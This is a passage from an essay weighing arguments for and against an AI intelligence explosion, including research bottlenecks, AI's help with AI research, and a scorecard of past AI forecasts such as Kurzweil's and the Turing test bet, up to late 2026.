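The third assumption matters little here, because a machine does not have to think as people do to improve itself. Kelly calls the fifth "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Physicists a thousand times as intelligent as today's would still need a particle collider, and nobody can make a cell age faster by thinking about it. Yudkowsky notes that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognize it as a way to cool a house. His example shows how much knowledge can do, but people acquired that knowledge through centuries of experiments, as Kelly would expect. AI research has an advantage over biology because its experiments run on computers, though they still take time and hardware.

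### Getting better at a task and getting better at learning

Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments against an explosion is that being good at a task differs from being able to improve at it. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, but the improvements to their learning method had come from people. People also find it easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning in general.

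Robin Hanson, an economist, had raised a related problem in a debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out to build tools for building better tools. His laboratory did not pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because a mouse makes people's work easier but doesn't change their brains. He argued that an AI that rewrote its own program would change the thing that does the inventing.

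Speech recognition was a favorable example for Walsh, because skill at recognizing words doesn't help in designing neural networks, while skill at programming does. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that propose ideas, run the experiments and write the papers, and others that improve the code for AI chips. Walsh's distinction still applies to these systems, since a model could become excellent at testing variations of a known method without ever finding a better method.

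He also argues from diminishing returns that if each improvement is half as large as the last, a machine can improve itself forever without doubling its original intelligence. This is true if the first improvement is 50%, but if it were 300%, the machine could become nearly seven times as intelligent. The limit can't be calculated without knowing the size of the first improvement.

Yudkowsky considered diminishing returns in a 2013 paper. He pointed out that natural selection turned an ape's brain into a human one in a few million years, without any sign that each addition was worth less than the one before. People have far more power over the world than chimpanzees do, which suggests that returns had not begun to diminish badly by the time humans evolved. But much of that power comes from culture, which lets people build on the discoveries of their ancestors, so a comparison of brains alone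 overstates what a better brain can do.

### Limits to intelligence

Even a strong self-improvement loop might soon hit a limit. Walsh mentions problems, such as checking every possible order of a delivery driver's stops, in which the work grows so quickly as they get larger that faster computers hardly help. But a dispatcher who knows the city well can find a decent route in minutes. Walsh concedes that AI mostly uses such shortcuts, but adds that they have limits too. People face the same limits, and a machine could be far better than people within them.

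Hutter asks what exactly would explode. He imagines a society of software minds whose computers keep getting faster. If their whole virtual world speeds up equally, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. Observers outside see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it. In the end it may look like noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data, so perhaps nobody would witness an intelligence explosion.

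Outsiders could still notice its effects. Hutter distinguishes a society that uses a fixed amount of matter more efficiently from one that turns more and more matter into computers. People could watch the efficient society with curiosity, but they would have to compete with the expanding one for resources, and he expects them to lose.

He also considers whether intelligence has a maximum. In tic-tac-toe it does, since no one can play better than a perfect player. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no computer can calculate all of it. Suppose a program's strength, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1 in one year, where 1 is perfect play. If strength is instead measured as 1/(1 − I), it goes to infinity over the same year, even though the program has only improved steadily until it plays perfectly.

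Hutter scores intelligence in general from 0 to 1 by averaging how well an agent achieves its goals across all environments that a computer could simulate, giving simpler ones more weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, which no real machine can equal. If people already score close to that maximum, there is little room for an explosion. Hutter doubts that they do but cannot rule it out. Kelly similarly asks of the fourth assumption why the limit could not be us. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had reached the upper limit so recently. I find no evidence from either side that human intelligence is a natural stopping point.

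### Whether ideas get harder to find

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He objects that proponents have not justified the growth they expect afterward. An intelligence explosion would be extraordinary, so only very good evidence should make it credible.

Hanson's economic history, which Hutter cites, makes an intelligence explosion look less extraordinary. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every month or even every week. But two earlier jumps are few to extrapolate from, and growth was roughly steady between them, whereas Bostrom's model requires growth to keep accelerating.

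Thorstad's most important reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold.

Thorstad uses that figure against Bostrom, who supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which on Bostrom's formula would mean that resistance falls as machines improve. But the effort was not constant, so resistance was rising. He finds Bostrom's other evidence weak too. For example, a machine could learn a lot from the Library of Congress, but humanity already has it and is not superintelligent.

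He also rejects Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had observed that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the computer. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to invent a computer.

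These are strong objections to Bostrom's version, in which improvement gets easier, but an explosion can happen even if improvement gets harder. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law produced 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. If each doubling also doubled the amount of research being done, each would take only 57% as long as the one before, and all the doublings together would take less than 2.4 times as long as the first.

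A commenter on a summary of the paper by Harris made the same point in economic terms. Standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth, even with steeply diminishing returns, if machines can do most kinds of work and the economy can keep producing more of them. Another commenter replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, only one of several reasons for doubt. Proponents still have to show that the loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

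Thorstad would reply to the calculation above that doubling a machine's transistors would not make it twice as good at research. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey that found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks.

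The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks, because their ratings work like a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points of advantage in chess multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in points means an exponential rise in odds. More fundamentally, nobody knows which scale matters for designing AI.

Research effort could also double without any machine becoming more intelligent. If better software halves the computing power that an artificial researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines an explosion driven by software alone, on a fixed amount of hardware. The risk would be especially high because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, without the visible construction of new factories to give warning.

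### Bottlenecks

More researchers help only if a shortage of researchers is holding the research back. Thorstad observes that if nine tenths of a process become instantaneous and the last tenth does not speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Chip factories, power plants and mines are obvious candidates for the part that does not speed up.

A tenfold limit would prevent infinite growth but would still fit ten years of progress into one. The limit can also rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, including some that only people can do. Cheaper AI does more of the tasks that machines can already handle, but only more capable AI reduces the number left to people. In Thorstad's example, if people's share fell from a tenth to a hundredth, the limit would rise from 10 to 100. The model leaves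 out a shortage of computing power for experiments, which could hold up progress even if AI could do every task.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious a shortage of computing power would be by asking whether researchers and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are partly substitutes if careful thought can replace some experiments, and complements if extra researchers add little without extra computing power. If they are complements, millions of artificial researchers would mostly wait for their turn on the computers.

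Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including their staff, salaries, computing power and its price, for various years between 2014 and 2024. They used the data to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, which measures how much the mix of the two changes when their relative prices change. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

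When they counted computing power directly, they got about 2.6, which favors an explosion. But the largest models had grown enormously, and a laboratory may have to test its ideas on models of nearly that size. When they counted how many such experiments a laboratory could run, they got about −0.1. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is close enough to zero that the difference could be measurement error. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

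The data were rough because the staff numbers included people who did no research, and one reported ratio of OpenAI's spending in 2024 stood in for the ratio at every company in every year. Even perfect data would not settle the main question of how large an experiment has to be before researchers can trust it. Better software might also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so that the number of researchers and the number of experiments could grow together. That would not help if laboratories used all the computing power they saved on larger models and kept testing at the new size.

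*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds data and the computing power for training and running models to the list of possible bottlenecks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the boost that better AI gives to research with the growing difficulty of the problems, and also accounts for the delay before an improvement increases research ability. If training and testing a new model takes four months, even a brilliant idea can't help produce the next one until four months later.

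### What AI has done for AI research so far

Self-improvement has already begun in a weak form. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and a computer tests them, had made one part of the training of its Gemini models 23% faster. AlphaEvolve itself ran on versions of Gemini, so Gemini had helped to speed up its own training. But the whole training run became only 1% faster, because that part took up about a twentieth of the time.

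Laboratories also ask their employees how much AI helps them. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported on average that they used Claude in about 60% of their work and were about 50% more productive with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later self-assessment that put productivity at about four times the level without AI. People who use these tools every day know them well, but they can't observe how much they would have done without them.

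METR had made such a comparison in early 2025. It had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterward believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since. In a follow-up published in February 2026, programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error was wide enough that AI may have made no difference. METR warned that many programmers now refused to do tasks without AI, so the tasks left in the study may have been those where it helped least.

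The first result is a strong reason to distrust self-assessments, though it doesn't show how useful current systems are. Even a real fourfold gain for each employee would not make research four times as fast. If half of a project's time goes to programming and half to waiting for experiments, making the programming four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast.

The recent paper *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* states that self-improving systems show promise in programming, but that their effect on the efficiency of the most advanced AI research is unclear. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that weak self-improvement loops are probably already operating, for instance when models produce data that later models learn from, and that physical work such as making chips will slow them down. It proposes looking for laws that would predict from the first few rounds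 of self-improvement where progress will level off.

Such a law would give a direct estimate of r and of how long it lasts. To find one, someone would have to hold the number of chips and staff fixed, let each model help build the next, and measure whether the intervals between equally large improvements get shorter or longer. Faster progress at the laboratories is not enough to establish the law, because they have been adding chips and staff at the same time.

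## How the predictions and the dismissals have fared

Some forecasts about machines are now old enough to check, as are many confident statements about what machines could not do. It is still too early to say whether AI's help with AI research will lead to an intelligence explosion.

### What makes a forecast checkable

To score a forecast, people need a date, an observable outcome and a judge with no stake in the result. Anyone can check "at least five millimeters of rain at the airport tomorrow" against the rain gauge, but "unsettled weather is on its way" is too vague to be proved wrong.

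A forecast with a date can still be too vague to judge. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked volunteers to grade those predictions. According to prediction 85, workers' own learning is a growing part of most jobs, which complicates "the issue", but one reader could only guess what the issue was.

Simpler sentences can be ambiguous too. Readers discussing *Assessing Kurzweil*, an earlier exercise of the same kind, noticed that "X is Y" might mean always, usually or at least once. If someone predicts that students will learn from software, a strict judge might count the prediction as true only if nearly all students do, while a generous one might accept a single classroom. Judges also have to decide whether a paragraph is one prediction or several. If three of its four statements come true, it is false as a single prediction but 75% correct when each statement is scored separately.

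Rodney Brooks has made his forecasts easier to score. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He began grading them once a year with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He is not a neutral judge of his own work, but readers can check his grades against the original wording.

### Early dates for human-level AI

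Two of the oldest forecasts did not come true. *Timeline of AI timelines* includes a 1965 forecast by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Machines still could not do this in 1985. Turing's 1950 forecast was more careful. He expected that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the computer from the person after five minutes of questioning. No program was that good in 2000.

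Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, gave theoretical reasons to expect such predictions to be poor, then examined the 95 they had collected. The experts disagreed considerably with one another. But the paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study therefore doesn't show whether experts know more than other people about when human-level AI will arrive.

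A collection of published dates also overrepresents people who like to publish them. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed several dozen computer scientists, and most correctly thought human-level AI was at least four decades away. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have entered the whole survey as one prediction, giving dozens of cautious people the same weight as a single enthusiast.

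### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* recounts Kurzweil's explanation that he began studying rates of technological change because businesses often build exactly what they intended but at the wrong time. This set a demanding standard for his own forecasts, because one that came true ten years late would not have helped those businesses.

In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong asked other people to grade the forecasts in Kurzweil's 1999 book, first those for 2009 and later those for 2019. For the second round he split the text into 105 statements. Of the 46 people who volunteered, 34 sent back grades, and 24 of those graded every statement. The results for 2009 come from *Assessing Kurzweil*, and those for 2019 from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were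 Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Verdict | Forecasts for 2009 | Forecasts for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 14% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 29% | 52% |

According to Slashdot, Armstrong considered the 2009 result pretty good for ten-year predictions, but it is about half the score Kurzweil gave himself. Part of the gap may come from how the judges divided and read the text, since one reader who required every part of a prediction to be right scored the 2009 predictions at 10% to 20%.

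The twenty-year forecasts did much worse. Kurzweil did badly on virtual reality. He expected phone calls in 2019 to include three-dimensional images so realistic that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available.

These misses raise doubts about the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil has long argued that people underestimate the distant future because they imagine progress at today's pace, but in these cases he allowed for acceleration and overestimated the future.

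The percentages are hard to interpret because they don't account for how difficult each prediction was. Someone who predicted in 1999 that people would still cook dinner in 2019 would have scored 100% without showing any foresight. A fair comparison would need other people's forecasts from 1999 on the same subjects. The grades also combine largely unrelated subjects, and someone who was wrong about virtual reality could still be right about machine intelligence.

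### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is much better specified than these, because he has $20,000 at stake. In *Bet 1* (2002), the first long-term bet administered by the Long Now Foundation, Mitch Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

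Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, explained the rules. In each trial, three judges question one computer and three people by text, and each judge spends two hours with each of the four. The computer has to do two things to pass:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank all four from least to most human, it must do at least as well as two of the three people.

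A committee runs the test, with a seat for each man and one for somebody they both accept.

The ranking partly addresses Lanier's worry that a computer might pass because the judge's standards have fallen. A lenient judge will be lenient toward the people too, so the leniency won't raise the computer's rank. But the ranking won't help if people have started to write like chatbots.

Shorter tests have produced claims of success. In June 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of its judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking, published a transcript and expected a long period of dubious claims. He deserves credit for rejecting a result that seemed to favor him.

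In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran a much better experiment. Each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. They therefore identified the person correctly in only 27% of conversations, far below Turing's 70%, so his forecast had come true about 25 years late.

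The experiment also shows that a five-minute conversation can reveal little. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, fooled the judges 23% of the time. Without the instructions to act like a young person, GPT-4.5 fooled them only 36% of the time. Kapor's judges will have two hours and can ask about anything a person might have experienced or imagined.

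Neither Ray Kurzweil nor Mitchell Kapor has won their bet yet. In July 2025, the prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance. That October, forecasters on Metaculus answering Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that one would.

Kurzweil could lose the bet even if machines are as intelligent as people. A judge could recognize a computer because it shows too much knowledge or never makes mistakes in arithmetic, so a machine has to hide some of its abilities to pass. AI companies mostly train their products to say that they are machines, and nobody has much reason to build one that can pose as a person for two hours. The bet is a fair test of Kurzweil's prediction, but it is a worse measure of the "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans" that,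 as quoted by AI Impacts, he thinks a pass would indicate.

### Five statements about what machines could not do

Anyone can make the critics look foolish by collecting their worst sentences. The five examples below include a clear success and cover six decades.

In 1965, the year of Simon's forecast, Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI's early successes would not lead to general intelligence and that its methods were about to stall. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his criticism as one of its five case studies. Simon and Dreyfus were looking at the same programs, and Dreyfus was right about the next twenty years. He later went wrong by drawing conclusions about what computers can't do from evidence about the programs of his time.

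In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought this would take general intelligence, and that a program with general intelligence might sometimes refuse to play because it was bored with chess. In 1997 Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, a program that could only play chess. Hofstadter was wrong, but his mistake is also a warning to optimists, because a task that seems to need general intelligence may turn out not to need it.

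Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors were right in 2012 that no computer could write a program from the mathematical description of an arbitrary function, but that stopped being true within about ten years.

Brooks predicted in 2018 that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo opened its service in San Francisco to everyone in June 2024. Most people would say that Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic, though a strict judge might object that the cars sometimes stop a short walk from the address. He also predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and that prediction still looks likely to hold.

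The most recent example is from the summer of 2025, when Tyler Austin Harper, a writer for The Atlantic, wrote that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes this along with similar lines from several magazines. Like "unsettled weather is on its way", Harper's claim can't be scored, because he would presumably not accept any performance as evidence of understanding.

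The critics did best when they described the machines that existed at the time. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) objects that some researchers "unfoundedly ascribe" general reasoning ability to AI systems. That claim is about the evidence available in August 2024. It may have been fair then, but it doesn't apply to later systems.

Cory Doctorow made a different mistake when he called AI "just a word guessing program" in a speech he published in December 2025. This roughly describes how developers first train language models, but it puts no limit on what the models can do, because a program that guesses every next word of a correct proof has written the proof.

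### What machines had done by the end of 2026

A true statement about machines can quickly become outdated, as an example from mathematics shows. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the infinitely many points where a certain function is zero. It says that all of these points, except some that are easy to find, lie on a single line. Their positions determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude model had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a related result in the attempt, and a skeptic could have correctly cited that failure for about three months.

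On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which uses Lean to write out mathematics, and the organization that develops Lean both certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement.

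They checked it with several independent programs, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect argument. This matters because Lean has had bugs. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that the part of Lean that does the checking is small and that people have rewritten it in several languages, so a mistake in one version is unlikely to occur in the others. This meets the conditions for a fair score unusually well, because the outcome is exact and the programs' verdict doesn't depend on who wins.

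Alpöge directed the investigation, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, about 900 pages long and made without AI, also became public that day. According to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*, readers using AI have since found potential problems in Masullo's proof.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 13 rows and 13 columns, each formula has over six billion products. A well-known shortcut finds the determinant in roughly 13³, or about 2,200, steps. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that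 no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

The new proofs show that he was right. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, however they are arranged. A machine could not have shown this by trying shortcuts, because there are infinitely many. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that Anthropic's 70-page paper names an internal research model as its author. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied versions in Lean, and that Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers.

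Paid work has no proof checker, so people have to judge the results. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project had taken a freelancer about 29 hours. The agents received the same instructions and files, and evaluators judged whether their work was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

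In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models scored about 21%. The increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is large, but the best model still fell short on most of the projects.

### Tasks with an answer key and tasks without one

Hofstadter's mistake about chess is relevant to these results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so the same models might be poor at tasks such as planning a wedding.

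Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that this is already happening. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and those whose results are easy to verify, where AI has advanced rapidly. A developer can let a model attempt a proof thousands of times and reward it whenever a proof checker accepts the result. Wedding planning can't be trained this way, because a couple will hold only one wedding and the guests may disagree about whether it went well.

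The researchers base their view on tests in which they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers the agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat such tests regularly with better models, which makes their view easier to check than most.

OpenAI's mathematical results fit this picture in one respect. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) describes how the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems that people had already chosen, and in October released 722 manuscripts. Even if each manuscript solved a different problem, the model failed on more than four out of five, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts that had no Lean proof. A company can tolerate many failures if it has a way to recognize the successes, but otherwise it would have to read everything the model produced.

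There is also evidence against the chasm. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human evaluators, have risen very quickly, though its projects come with a written brief and so fall somewhere between proving a theorem and planning a wedding. Anthropic's August experiment gives a small example of what a researcher does when a project takes an unexpected turn. While working on something else, Claude noticed a result nobody had asked for, offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

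Kapoor and his co-authors are probably right that AI has improved more on tasks with an answer key than on tasks without one. It is less clear that the gap is still growing, because the lack of an answer key makes progress hard to measure as well as hard to train for.

### The four claims in December 2026

The capability claim has largely held up. Machines now exceed nearly everyone at proving theorems and at many kinds of programming, and critics who predicted otherwise have mostly been wrong. But the claim covers all intellectual tasks, and a system that fails on more than half of a set of freelance projects and writes research papers that reviewers reject does not yet meet that standard. Still, the evidence favors the claim clearly enough that anyone who expects machines to stop short of it should say where they will stop.

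The claim about pace has two parts, the dates and the reasons for them. The dates seem much more plausible than they did ten years ago. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test is clear, but a machine could fail it and still be as capable as most people, since nearly everyone in 1911 would have failed it too.

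His co-founder Shane Legg provisionally gives a 65% chance that a system able to do the kinds of thinking people typically do will exist before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Both men work for a company that sells AI, so their confidence deserves little weight. But Legg had already published a forecast centered on 2028 in 2011, when it did not benefit Google, and he has hardly moved it since, so Floridi's complaint that the date always stays a comfortable distance away does not apply to him.

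Kurzweil's reasons have fared worse than his dates. The models of the brain that he expected by now do not exist, and the price of computing is falling much too slowly to support his calculation of 2045. The feedback that Good described may account for some of the progress in AI instead. Shapira, in *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, mentions a METR assessment that in October 2026 research at Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, mostly because of AI. If machines do reach human level by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, it will be largely for reasons other than the ones he gave.

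The mind claim can hardly be tested against the record, because nobody has proposed an outcome that would settle it. Kurzweil also made a related forecast that can be checked, that people would come to believe machines were conscious. In a 2024 study by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some degree of experience. This forecast is therefore coming true, though that doesn't show whether machines are conscious.

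The transformation claim has the least evidence behind it so far. In December 2026, people still go to work, fall ill and die at about the usual ages, and nobody has uploaded their mind to a computer. Kapoor and his co-authors do not expect better AI alone to change this quickly. They call AI transformative and think it will keep improving fast, but expect people and organizations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves. Narayanan and Kapoor set out a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

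The history of electricity supports their argument. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. The comparison may mislead if AI, unlike electric motors, can help with the rebuilding.

Being slow to adopt AI also protects institutions better against disappointing tools than against attacks. A hospital can take ten years to decide whether to let an AI diagnose its patients, but it can't control when a criminal uses one to attack its computers. Kapoor and his co-authors recognize this and consider society's ability to withstand such harm the most neglected part of AI safety.

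One hopeful prediction is that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. The usual objection is that AI may find new drugs quickly, but the trials will still take years. Some who discuss it accept the objection but ask whether trials have to take that long, for instance whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. If so, an AI that predicted side effects accurately could shorten the wait, but regulators would first need good reasons to trust it.
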